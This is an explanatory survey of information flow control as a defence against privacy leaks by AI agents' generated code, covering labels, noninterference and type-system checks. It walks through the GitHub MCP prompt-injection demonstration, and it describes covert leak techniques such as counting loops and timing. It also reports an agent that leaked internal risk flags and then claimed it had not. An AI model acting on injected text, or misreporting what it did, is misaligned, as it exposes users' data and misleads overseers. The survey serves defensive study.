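# Information Flow Control and the Prevention of Privacy Leaks by Generated Code

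## What is information flow control, and what does it add to permissions?

Information flow control is a computer security technique that governs where data may go after a program has read it. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where the data came from, who may read it or how far to trust it. The label stays with the data as the program copies and computes with it. When data is about to leave for an outside party, the system checks the label and blocks the output if that recipient is not allowed. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s, largely for military computers. It matters again because AI models now write and run small programs with access to a person's mail, files and identity documents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) places flow control after access control, with permissions determining who obtains the data and flow control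 determining what the data may then influence and whom it may reach.

### Six permitted lines and a leak

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. A tool call is a single request, for example to search a mailbox or fetch a web page, which ordinary software carries out. Many tools now sit behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and outside services. Some agents make one call at a time and read the result before choosing the next. Others write a short program containing all the calls, known as generated code, which a computer runs on the user's data, often without anyone reading it first. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, see an advantage in having the program written out, because standard methods for analysing control flow and data flow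 then apply to the agent's plan.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check her in for a flight, the errand that Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, use as their running example. The agent might write this:

```python
dob = store.read("date_of_birth")
booking = store.read("booking_reference")
page = web.fetch(AIRLINE_CHECKIN_PAGE)
address = find_email_address(page)
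body = f"Please check in {booking}. Date of birth: {dob}"
email.send(to=address, body=body)
```

The user has granted three permissions: to read her private store, to fetch web pages and to send email. Every line stays within them. But the script sends her date of birth to `address`, which it takes from the web page. If the page shows the airline's check-in desk, the email goes where she wanted. If the page also contains an advertiser's address, or one planted in a customer comment, the same six lines send her date of birth to a stranger. The leak arises from the connection between the first line and the last, which none of the three permissions describes.

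Tighter permissions don't fully solve this problem. The script needs access to the store to check her in. A rule allowing email only to the airline would prevent emails to the stranger, but a faulty script could still send the airline her salary or medical records, because the rule doesn't restrict what the emails contain.

Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access control mechanisms regulated immediate access to an object, but not where its information could go afterwards. Sandhu's 1993 survey, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example. Tom owns a confidential file that Dick may read and Harry may not. Dick copies the contents into a new file. Because Dick owns the copy, he can let Harry read it, and every access check succeeds. Dick could also leak the file unintentionally. If he opens it in a text editor that Harry wrote, the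 editor can make the copy and grant Harry access while Dick types. Generated code is more like the editor than like someone who leaks a file deliberately. The user is honest, but the program running with her rights may still do something she never wanted.

Encryption and sandboxes leave the same gap. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a script that has to put a date of birth into an email needs the readable value, and an encrypted connection will still carry the message to the wrong recipient. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. The check-in script needs both the private store and the mail service, so a sandbox that lets the script work also lets `dob` pass from one to the other. *Data Flow Control* (2026), a paper on agents that query databases, makes the general point that existing mechanisms govern permissions or data at rest, but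 not data in use.

### From clearances to labels on variables

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula gave the first systematic answer, a model that extended military clearances to running programs. As Sandhu presents it, every file and program carries a label, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and two rules apply on top of the ordinary permissions. A program may read only files at or below its own label, and it may write only to files at or above it. If Tom and Dick are at secret and Harry is at unclassified, Harry's editor can no longer leak Tom's file to him. While it runs at secret it can read the file, but any copy it makes is also secret, so Harry cannot open it. The write rule applies only to programs, on the assumption that a cleared officer, unlike a program, can be trusted to write an unclassified memo.

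The model has limits that still matter. The two rules would not stop Harry if he also had a secret clearance, because they restrict flows between labels, not between people who share a label. A program can also signal through side effects, such as by using up memory in a pattern that another program observes. Sandhu treats such covert channels as outside the scope of lattice models. Finally, the label applies to the whole program, so under Bell and LaPadula's rules a check-in script that could read the date of birth could send nothing to the public side, not even a question about baggage.

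Denning contributed a general model that works at whatever level of detail the designer picks, whether files, segments of memory or single program variables. A *source* is a place where labelled data enters a program, such as `store.read`, and a *sink* is a place where data leaves for an outside party, such as `email.send`. One tool call can be both. For example, `web.fetch` brings a page in but also sends a request out, so a script that put `dob` in the requested address would disclose it, even though that line of code appears only to read data. Stanley and colleagues therefore treat every tool call as a possible sink.

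The model has two ingredients besides the labels. The first is a relation, written A → B, meaning that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The other is an operation, written A ⊕ B, that gives the label for anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. If a statement computes b from the inputs a₁ to aₙ, and L(x) stands for the label of x, the statement is secure when

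L(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(aₙ) → L(b).

Denning showed that, under a few assumptions, the labels form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a least label at or above both. This label is called their *join*, and A ⊕ B must equal it for the rules to be consistent. If a system permits `b := a` and then `c := b` but forbids `c := a`, it forbids something that any program can do in two steps, so permission to flow must carry over from one step to the next. If it permits `c := a + b` but forbids `c := a`, a program can set b to zero and get the forbidden result, so the label of a result must lie at or above the labels of all its inputs. Finally, if a and b may each flow to c separately, a program can bring both there and multiply them, so the system gains nothing by giving the product a stricter label than c has. The product's label should therefore be the *least* label at or above those of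 a and b.

This bookkeeping lets a checker work through a program one statement at a time, because if every statement is secure, every sequence of them is secure too. That was a considerable gain in 1976. Michael Harrison and colleagues had just shown that for systems built on access rights alone, no general procedure can decide whether a right will eventually leak to a given process. Denning was looking for restrictions that would make the question easy to answer.

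The last step of Denning's argument excludes some reasonable policies, at least in their simplest form. *Data Flow Control* mentions a financial firm whose analyst may see advisory data and may see trading data, but may not combine them. By her reasoning, if both kinds of data may flow to the analyst's fixed label, their combination may too. Designers have to work around this. Sandhu reports a lattice model for a similar policy, the "Chinese Wall" used by consultancies, under which a consultant who has read one bank's files loses access to every other bank's.

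### Working out a join

A label can be a set of categories, as in Denning's example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Data computed from a medical and a financial record gets the label {medical, financial}, and it may flow only to places marked for both. The join of two labels is the union of their sets. Military systems combine such categories with ranks, and the number of possible labels grows fast. Sandhu cites a real scheme with four ranks and eight categories, which allows 1,024 labels, of which the organisation used 21.

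For private data it is often more natural to list the people who may read it. A shorter list is then a stricter label, and the join becomes the intersection: only those who could read all the inputs may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by engineers who build such checks into agents, gives an office example. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and its readers are {Alex, Priya}. Another comes from Marco, who is curious about the sales but has no right to see them yet, and its readers are {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, any reply it drafts carries the label

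{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent may show the draft to Alex but may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply. The label blocks the reply even if the agent wrote only that Alex will call on Monday, because the system tracks what the agent had read and does not assess what the reply reveals.

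In the check-in script, the labels attach to separate variables, which makes them more precise. Suppose the user allows three readers for her date of birth and booking reference: herself, the airline and her mail provider. The provider must be included because, as Stanley and colleagues point out, an email discloses its contents to the provider as well as to the recipient. The web page is public. `body` combines the two private values with fixed public text, so only the same three may read it. The system checks at `email.send` whether the owner of `address` is one of them. The airline's desk passes and the stranger fails, regardless of what led the model to write the script. But the check depends on a correct record of which addresses belong to the airline.

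### Secrecy and trust

The labels so far have concerned *confidentiality*, or who may learn the data, and they keep secret data from flowing to public places. *Integrity* labels concern how far the data can be trusted, and they keep untrusted data from flowing to places that need trustworthy data. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, just as a mixture of secret and public data is secret. Kenneth Biba proposed the integrity rules in the 1970s as a counterpart to those of Bell and LaPadula, whose model let an unclassified program write to a secret file and thus damage it.

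Sandhu shows that the two sets of rules have the same mathematics. Turn Biba's ordering upside down and his rules become Bell and LaPadula's, so one mechanism can enforce both. Each piece of data then needs two labels, though. If a single label served both purposes, a program could read and write only data with exactly its own label, and hardly anything would flow. With two labels the script looks like this:

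| Value | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| `dob`, `booking` | user, airline, mail provider | trusted |
| `page`, `address` | anyone | untrusted |
| `body` | user, airline, mail provider | trusted |

A system that checks integrity could refuse to let an untrusted value choose the recipient of an email. That rule also catches the planted address, though for a different reason. It stops the script even when the address is correct, and the user then has to confirm it. The rule is mainly useful against harm that involves no leak. Suppose that text on the page leads an agent to write to the airline and cancel the booking. The airline may read everything in that message, so the confidentiality check would allow it, and the user would lose her seat. GAAP, the design by Stanley and colleagues, does not cover this case. It guarantees only confidentiality, which means nobody has to decide which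 data is trustworthy.

### Records that explain and checks that block

Many organisations already keep provenance records, which list where a piece of data came from and the steps that produced it. An investigator can use a good record to find out how a date of birth reached a stranger's mailbox. Flow control uses much the same information, but before the message is sent. In Microsoft's scheme, a component separate from the model checks the labels before each tool call and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. *Data Flow Control* proposes building this kind of enforcement on database provenance, with policies such as keeping customer A's records out of the answers of an agent serving customer B.

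GAAP uses its log of past disclosures to check later ones. Suppose the log shows that the user's passport number went to an airline, and the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP labels the confirmation with the data the airline has already received, and asks the user about the passport number before sending anything to the friend. Without the log, the system couldn't tell what the confirmation might contain, and the user would have to notice for herself that her passport number may be in it. The question may be unnecessary, for example if the confirmation contains only a seat number. Annotations that describe what each service returns can narrow the label.

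### Leaks by attack and leaks by mistake

Agents leak private data in two ways, and permissions stop neither. One is *prompt injection*, in which a model reads text in data and obeys it as an instruction. Banning agents from following such text would break useful behaviour, because they also learn from documents how to use a tool or what a task involves. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish injected instructions from legitimate ones by their origin and by how far they change the task, and add that current agents have little ability to establish the origin.

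In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue, normally a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one saying that the game's author deserved more recognition and asking for a chapter about him based on the README files of all his repositories. The account's owner then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary.

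The agent could reach the private data because the MCP server works on the user's own account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. No software had malfunctioned. Claude Desktop, used in the demonstration, asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs note that many people switch to "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

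Flow control leaves all three in place but forbids the combination. Under the policy Microsoft describes for this attack, an agent that has taken in both untrusted and private data may not post to a public channel, but work entirely on public or entirely on private repositories is still allowed. Invariant Labs suggests limiting each session to one repository, which is easier to enforce but cruder, because it also prevents an agent from comparing two private repositories. The demonstration was run by a company that makes scanners for such attacks, on an account it had created, so it shows that the leak can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

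There is better evidence on leaks that happen without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues (June 2026), reports how the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested three unnamed large models on 12 routine office and personal tasks. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. The tasks covered five kinds of failure: not recognising sensitive data, sending it to the wrong audience, breaking a stated policy, handling more data than the task required, and opening records outside the task. One task closely resembled the check-in errand. The agent received a passport number, a date of birth and a card number, booked a flight, and entered the flight in a calendar that other people could see. Another language model graded each run against yes-or-no criteria,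 separately for correctness and for safety. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the model's verdicts on 95.6% of the criteria in the Korean runs and 99.3% in the Singaporean ones.

The models met most of the individual criteria, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. In the most striking case, a delivery enquiry, a pushy customer demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models did the job correctly every time but also disclosed some protected information every time, while the third was safe in every run. The two institutes got different scores from the same models on the same tasks, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the gap between doing a task and doing it safely.

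One refund case shows why a check should not rely on the model's own account of what it did. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them and later reported that it had not revealed any.

These agents made their tool calls one at a time and wrote no scripts, so the numbers do not measure generated code directly. Labels would have prevented some of the failures, but not all. A supplier's name labelled as readable only by staff could not have reached the customer, however hard he pushed. But in an onboarding task, the files mixed legitimate handover notes with passwords, health details and an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service). A single label on such a file would either hold back the notes or let the passwords through, so somebody has to label the parts separately.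 When an agent opens a record that the task did not call for, narrower permissions are the better remedy, because the fault occurs before any data moves towards a sink.

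## How can a program leak a secret it never copies?

So far the check-in script has put the date of birth itself into the email. Suppose the airline only wants to know whether the passenger is an adult, and the model writes this instead:

```python
dob = store.read("date_of_birth")
page = web.fetch(AIRLINE_CHECKIN_PAGE)
address = find_email_address(page)
note = "adult"
if dob.year > 2008:
    note = "minor"
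email.send(to=address, body=note)
```

The email contains one of two fixed words and no part of the date. Yet whoever receives it at `address`, even if that is a stranger, learns whether the user was born after 2008. A checker that follows only copies and calculations would treat `note` as public, because its value comes from a word in the program text, and would let the email go to anyone.

One such answer reveals little, but a program can ask many questions:

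```python
guess = 0
for year in range(1900, 2027):
    if dob.year == year:
        guess = year
```

At the end, `guess` holds the user's year of birth, although the program only ever set it to zero or to the value of a loop counter. Two more loops would recover the month and the day.

### Data and decisions

An *explicit flow* occurs when a program copies labelled data or computes a value directly from it, as the original script did with `body`. An *implicit flow* occurs when labelled data determines which instructions run, so that the outcome reveals something about the data. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) credits the distinction to Dorothy and Peter Denning, who published a method in 1977 for certifying that programs have neither kind of flow.

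To catch implicit flows, a checker keeps one extra label, the *program-counter label* or pc. It is the label of the conditions on which the current instruction's execution depends. At the top of the script pc is public. At `if dob.year > 2008` the checker joins the label of the condition to pc, and it restores the old pc where the two paths meet again. Assigning the result of an expression e to a variable x is then secure when

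L(e) ⊕ pc → L(x).

This is Denning's rule for a single statement with pc added to the inputs. In `note = "minor"`, the string "minor" is public, but pc allows only the user, the airline and the mail provider, so `note` needs a label at least that strict. The program can then email `note` to the airline's desk but not to the stranger. The label must also apply when the user was born in 1990 and the program skips the assignment, because "adult" reveals as much about her as "minor" would about a younger passenger. This is easy to enforce with a checker that analyzes the whole program in advance, but harder with a monitor that tracks only the instructions that execute.

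Tool calls need the same treatment as assignments. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an agent's script that emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if the user's account balance exceeds a threshold. The outsider learns something about the balance whether or not the email arrives. The pc rule forbids the call because the decision to make it depends on the balance.

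The rule can also produce false positives. If both branches set `note` to "adult", the email reveals nothing, but `note` still gets the strict label. To tell real leaks from false positives, researchers needed a definition of leaking that did not depend on how labels were assigned.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a requirement called noninterference for shared computer systems. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it as the requirement that deleting every command issued by users with high clearances would not change what users with low clearances observe. SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, credits it with giving military multilevel policies a formal basis.

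For a single program, noninterference means that changing the secret inputs changes nothing a public observer can see. Write M₁ =ₚ M₂ when two starting states contain the same public data, and out(C, M) for what the observer sees when program C starts from state M. Then C is noninterfering if, for all M₁ and M₂,

M₁ =ₚ M₂ implies out(C, M₁) = out(C, M₂).

If the script runs once for a user born in 1990 and once for a user born in 2012, with the web page and everything else the same, the stranger receives "adult" from one run and "minor" from the other, so the script violates the definition. "Public" here means whatever the observer is allowed to know. The airline is allowed to read the date of birth, so for the airline the two runs start from different public states, and the definition allows the two emails to differ.

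An auditor needs records of at least two runs to show a violation, because the violation is a difference between two runs. If the only record is of a run in which the script sent "adult" to a stranger, the auditor cannot show a violation, because a script that sends "adult" for every user would have sent the same email. Even an email with the user's exact date of birth would not be proof, since the program might send that date whoever the user is.

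Clarkson and Schneider turned this observation into a general theory. They model a run as a *trace*, a sequence of states, and a system as the set of traces it can produce. A system has an ordinary property if each of its traces, judged by itself, satisfies that property. Access control is an ordinary property, because at each step the requester either had the necessary right or did not. So is the rule that a program must never write to the network after reading a file. Noninterference is different, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on whole sets of traces a *hyperproperty*. Another example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second, since a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty,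 though they add that such policies have no universally accepted definition.

Noninterference is awkward to test because its definition covers every pair of starting states. Running the check-in script for a few invented users can expose a leak but cannot rule one out. Narrowing a program's behaviour can also introduce a leak, although it never breaks an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that requires only this. A second system that always outputs the secret bit does only what the first could have done, but it reveals the secret. A program can therefore be insecure even if it meets a loose specification that is secure.

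With labels, a checker can apply the pc rule to a program line by line, without comparing runs. However, the checker also rejects some harmless programs.

### What the observer can see

The strength of the noninterference guarantee depends on what out(C, M) includes. The Harvard computer scientist Stephen Chong uses Butler Lampson's 1973 classification to separate legitimate channels, such as files and network messages, from *covert channels*, such as running time, heat, noise and power consumption. The basic definition for programs includes only part of what legitimate channels carry. It compares the public values left at the end of two runs, and only when both runs finish. Small changes to the check-in script show which leaks this definition misses.

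Suppose the script sends the airline's page owner a fixed "hello", but first executes `while dob.year > 2008: pass`, an empty loop that never ends if the user is a minor. The email arrives only if the user is an adult. Any two runs that finish have sent the same message, so the program satisfies the definition. A crash has the same effect. If the script looks up an adult fare, finds none for a minor and stops with an error, the missing email reveals her age group.

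Timing can leak far more. A script could send two fixed emails, waiting one second between them for each year from 1900 to the user's birth year. The emails are identical for every user, but the gap between them reveals the year. The order of outputs can also leak a secret. If the script asks about baggage and then meals for an adult, but meals and then baggage for a minor, the recipient gets the same two messages either way, and their order reveals whether the user is a minor. A definition that compares whole sequences of outputs detects this leak, while one that compares only final states misses it.

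*Termination-insensitive noninterference* exempts runs that never finish. For a program that produces its result only at the end, it requires that if M₁ =ₚ M₂ and both runs finish, the public results are equal. Without the exemption, a checker would have to either ban loops that touch a secret or prove that every such loop eventually ends, which is difficult. Researchers long defended the exemption by arguing that it lets a program leak only one bit, namely whether it finished.

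### Counting until the messages stop

According to *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008), that argument fails for programs that send messages as they run. The basic definition is useless for such programs. A program that sends the secret to everyone and then loops forever satisfies the definition because it never finishes.

Askarov and colleagues therefore proposed a definition that covers intermediate outputs. Let K(o₁, …, oₙ) be the set of secrets that are compatible with the first n outputs. Under strict noninterference this set would never shrink, however many outputs the observer saw. Their termination-insensitive version requires

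K(o₁, …, oₙ, o) = ⋃ᵥ K(o₁, …, oₙ, v),

where v ranges over all values the next output could have. The observer may learn something from the fact that another output appeared, but nothing from which value it was. For a deterministic program this means that two runs with equal public inputs produce the same outputs in the same order, except that one may stop sooner.

The exception is large enough for a whole secret. Adapted to the check-in errand, the program they analysed looks like this:

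```python
for year in range(1900, 2027):
    email.send(to=stranger, body=str(year))
    while year == dob.year:
        pass
```

The stranger receives 1900, 1901 and so on until the emails stop, and the last one gives the year of birth. Each email contains only a public counter. The inner loop depends on the secret, but the pc rule allows it because it assigns nothing and sends nothing. After that loop, pc is public again, even though the program gets past it only if the guess was wrong. A more direct program that counts up to `dob.year`, sends each number and then hangs would behave identically, but a checker would reject it because it sends inside a loop controlled by the secret.

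Askarov and colleagues wrote versions of the leaking program for three tools that check information flow: Jif for Java, FlowCaml for a dialect of ML, and the SPARK Examiner for Ada. All three accept the program because they build on the Dennings' method. In FlowCaml, a stack overflow worked just as well as the endless loop.

They also proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of counting. After each output, either the next one arrives or the program has stopped for good, so an observer who waits for t outputs can tell apart at most t + 1 cases. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so a program needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs to distinguish them all reliably. If every value is equally likely, watching t outputs raises the chance of guessing the secret by at most t/2ᴺ. These bounds apply to deterministic programs and do not account for timing.

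Askarov and colleagues measured how fast a program can leak a secret this way. They replaced printing with a function that stored the latest number in shared memory, and had a second process check whether the number was still changing. On a 3 GHz processor, the program leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. At that rate, a credit card number with 15 significant digits, or about 50 bits, would take about 18½ days to leak, and a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible to leak.

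The result is reassuring for keys but much less so for personal data, which can have far fewer possible values. There are only about 46,000 possible dates of birth since 1900, and a booking reference of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, fewer than a 32-bit number. Sending emails is far slower than writing to memory, though, and the bound suggests limiting a script to one email per run, so that it can reveal at most whether the email arrived. The limit must also cover repeated runs. Garby and colleagues point out that an ordinary retry loop around an agent's program can extract a secret one bit at a time.

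### Settling for explicit flows

Many practical systems don't track implicit flows. They use *taint tracking*, which carries labels through copies and calculations but usually not through branches. Perl has it built in, Ruby had it until 2022, and TaintDroid used it to detect phone apps that send private data, such as the user's location, to third parties.

Schoepe and colleagues set out to say what such a tracker guarantees. Their starting point was a definition by Volpano for a simple programming language. Take any run, list the assignments and outputs it executed, and drop the branches. The remaining straight-line program must be noninterfering. Schoepe and colleagues extended this idea to other languages, including machine code, where a program can read its own instructions as data and deleting the branches would change what it computes. Instead of extracting a list of statements, they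 describe how each step changes the stored data and what it outputs. If g is the combined effect of all the steps in a run, *explicit secrecy* requires that for every such g, and for all M₁ and M₂,

M₁ =ₚ M₂ implies out(g, M₁) = out(g, M₂).

For a user born in 1990, the script with the adult note reduces to setting `note` to "adult" and sending it. For a user born in 2012, it reduces to setting `note` to "adult", changing it to "minor" and sending that. Each sequence would send the same word whatever date of birth was in the store, so the script satisfies explicit secrecy. It still leaks whether the user is an adult, because the date of birth determines which sequence runs, and explicit secrecy doesn't account for that. The original script violates explicit secrecy because it copies the date into the email.

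Explicit secrecy and noninterference each accept some programs that the other rejects. For example, a program that outputs a secret h if h is zero, and otherwise outputs zero, always outputs zero. It is therefore noninterfering, but it violates explicit secrecy because one of its branches copies the secret, and a taint tracker would stop it when it took that branch. Explicit secrecy allows leaks through branch conditions, but Schoepe and colleagues prove that a program satisfying it reveals nothing about its secrets beyond what the results of those conditions reveal.

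The main reason to accept this is that the resulting systems are usable. Tracking branches properly requires knowing what a program would have done on the path it did not take, which is hard in flexible languages such as JavaScript. Noninterference also forbids much ordinary behaviour. A login page that answers "access denied" reveals that the password was wrong, so it violates noninterference unless someone declares an exception. Explicit secrecy allows this answer because it contains no part of the password.

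Agents make the problem worse because they choose each tool call after reading the results of earlier ones. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) chose explicit secrecy for FIDES, a Microsoft design that tracks labels through an agent's messages and tool calls. They argue that noninterference would effectively ban any tool call with publicly visible effects after any call that may read private data. An agent that had opened the user's private store could not then fetch the airline's page, because even a page request shows up in the website's statistics. In their view, explicit secrecy combined with rules about which actions an agent may take is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. They acknowledge that someone who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer limited information, and their model excludes timing and network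 packet length.

How much information leaks this way depends on who wrote the program. A well-meaning programmer may write a few branches on private data, like the one that chooses between "adult" and "minor", and each reveals a small fact. An adversary can write the loop that fills `guess` and send the result to himself. That program also satisfies explicit secrecy, because every value of `guess` comes from a constant or a public counter. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe for malicious code, because its author can choose which flows to use.

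An attacker may or may not control the branches in generated code. If a model writes the check-in script from the user's request alone, and the web page is only data for the finished script, the page's owner cannot choose which branches the script contains. Taint tracking then has to handle mostly accidental leaks. If the model reads the page before it writes the script, a prompt injection can shape the code, and it is safer to assume that the page's author chose the branches. Generated code also gives an attacker more opportunity to leak data than an agent that picks one tool call at a time, because a loop can test thousands of conditions in a single run.

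## How are flows checked before a program runs?

A program can leak data through the instructions a branch skips, so a checker that analyzes the whole program text can catch leaks that one monitoring a single run can miss. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, designed such a checker as an addition to an ordinary compiler. A program certified this way needs far fewer checks while it runs, and certification does not slow it down. Myers and Liskov (2000), in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, add that a check that fails during a run can itself reveal something about the data, whereas a compiler error depends only on the program text.

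### Certification in a compiler

In the Dennings' scheme, the programmer declares a fixed label for every variable, and constants are public. The compiler applies Denning's rule at each assignment, checking that the join of the labels in the expression may flow to the label of the variable being assigned.

To check a branch, the compiler collects the labels of all the variables that the branch can change and takes their greatest lower bound, the strictest label that lies at or below all of them. If information with the condition's label may flow to that bound, it may flow to every variable the branch can change, so the compiler does not need to carry a program-counter label into each statement. For example, the compiler rejects a branch on the date of birth that changes both a private and a public variable, because the greatest lower bound of their labels is public. The check takes little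 computation because the compiler needs only one running label for the inputs and one for the destinations.

Array indexes and errors can create less obvious flows. Suppose an array `seen` contains only zeros and a program executes `seen[dob.year] = 1`. The stored value is a constant, but its position reveals the year, so the compiler also checks that the label of the index may flow to the array. To leak a secret number through an error, a program could repeatedly add it to a running total, writing a public counter to a file each time, until the total overflows and the program crashes. Dividing the largest possible total by the last counter approximates the secret. The Dennings propose switching off the handling of such errors unless the programmer has declared a response, and checking that response as a kind of branch.

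### Labels as types

The Dennings argued that their compiler certifies only secure programs, but for years nobody proved this in terms of what programs compute. Some later proofs attached a label to every value during execution and showed that the compiler's checks were consistent with those labels, but did not establish that the labels themselves were right. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, rewrote the rules as a type system, like the rules many compilers use to stop a program from adding a number to a word. They could then compare the rules with ordinary execution, in which values have no labels.

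Take two labels, L for public and H for private, with L ≤ H. An expression has type τ if it reads only variables labelled τ or lower. A variable labelled τ has type τ var. A command has type τ cmd if it assigns only to variables labelled τ or higher. The rules for the four main constructs are:

| Construct | Conditions | Type of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | x : τ var, e : τ | τ cmd |
| c; c′ | c : τ cmd, c′ : τ cmd | τ cmd |
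| if e then c else c′ | e : τ, c : τ cmd, c′ : τ cmd | τ cmd |
| while e do c | e : τ, c : τ cmd | τ cmd |

In each row, all parts must have the same τ, but the checker may adjust them to match. It can raise an expression from L to H, because treating public data as private does no harm. It can lower a command from H cmd to L cmd, because a command that writes only to private variables also meets the looser condition for L cmd. It cannot lower an expression from H to L or raise a command from L cmd to H cmd.

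The check-in script from the previous section sets `note` to "adult", changes it to "minor" if `dob.year > 2008`, and emails it to `address`. The small language that Volpano and colleagues studied has no email, and a program produces output by assigning to a memory location. So let `email.send` be an assignment to a location called `outbox`. The address comes from a web page that nobody has fetched yet, so the checker has to assume that anyone might receive the message, and `outbox` is public. The programmer can label `note` either way:

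| Line | `note` labelled L | `note` labelled H |
|---|---|---|
| `dob = store.read("date_of_birth")` | H cmd | H cmd |
| `page = web.fetch(AIRLINE_CHECKIN_PAGE)` | L cmd | L cmd |
| `address = find_email_address(page)` | L cmd | L cmd |
| `note = "adult"` | L cmd | H cmd |
| `if dob.year > 2008: note = "minor"` | **rejected** | H cmd |
| `email.send(to=address, body=note)` | L cmd | **rejected** |

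With a public `note`, the condition has type H and the assignment inside the branch has type L cmd. The checker may not lower the condition or raise the assignment, so no τ fits the rule for conditionals. With a private `note`, the branch type-checks, and the checker can lower its type to L cmd to combine it with the neighbouring commands. But the last line then assigns a private value to the public `outbox`, so the script fails to compile in both cases. It would compile with a private `note` if `outbox` were also private, meaning that only the airline and the other permitted readers could receive the message.

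### What the soundness theorem proves

A *sound* analysis misses no flow of the kind it claims to cover. Volpano and colleagues proved that every program satisfying the typing rules has termination-insensitive noninterference, the property from the previous section that compares the public results of two runs that both finish. The theorem holds for any label τ, where everything labelled τ or lower counts as public.

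The proof uses the meanings of the types. When a program assigns a value to a variable that the observer can see, the rules guarantee that the right-hand side reads only variables that the observer can also see, so both runs store the same value. If the observer cannot see the variable, the assignment doesn't affect the comparison. If a loop's condition depends only on visible variables, both runs repeat the loop the same number of times. Otherwise, the loop's body cannot change any visible variable, so the number of repetitions doesn't matter.

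The restriction to runs that finish is necessary because the rules also accept the endless loop in Askarov and colleagues' attack. The loop's body changes nothing, so the checker can give the loop type H cmd and then lower that to L cmd.

The theorem also requires the language to be deterministic. If a program stores a random number in a public variable, two runs from the same state can end differently, which violates the theorem even though no secret has leaked. Volpano and colleagues also doubt that one could say what the analysis guarantees if programmers can declare untrusted data trusted.

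The proof also justified making one rule more permissive, which the checker's own bookkeeping could not have done. Suppose a program branches on the date of birth and, inside the branch, creates a public temporary variable containing "minor". Information has flowed from a private variable to a public one, but the program can pass. The flow is harmless because the rules prevent the branch from copying that information to any public variable that still exists after the branch ends.

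### Why some harmless programs fail

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether any run of it leaks private data. Such a checker could also be used to determine whether any program P that handles no private data finishes. If we add a final line to P that emails the date of birth to a stranger, the combined script leaks if and only if P finishes. Deciding whether a program finishes is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for all programs.

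Denning and Denning used a reduction of this kind to justify an easier test. Their compiler asks whether the program text specifies a forbidden flow, whether or not any run could carry it out. It therefore rejects this harmless script, adapted from their example:

```python
if len(page) == 0:
    if len(page) != 0:
        email.send(to=stranger, body=dob)
```

The email can never be sent, because the page cannot be both empty and not empty. A more sophisticated checker could detect this contradiction, but no checker can detect every such contradiction. Checking while the program runs can't be exact either. The Dennings cite a result by Anita Jones and Richard Lipton that no mechanism can reject all insecure executions and no secure ones.

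Designers can still reduce the number of false positives. One way is to let a variable's label change from line to line:

```python
text = str(dob)
text = "Which desk handles baggage?"
email.send(to=address, body=text)
```

The email contains nothing private, but the rules above reject the script because they give `text` one label throughout. If that label is private, the last line fails, and if it is public, the first line fails. A *flow-sensitive* analysis works out the label of `text` after each line, so it accepts the script. With a flow-insensitive checker, the programmer can get the script accepted by using a different variable for the question.

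Functions cause a similar problem:

```python
def tidy(text):
    return text.strip()

birthday = tidy(str(dob))
question = tidy(" Which desk handles baggage? ")
email.send(to=address, body=question)
```

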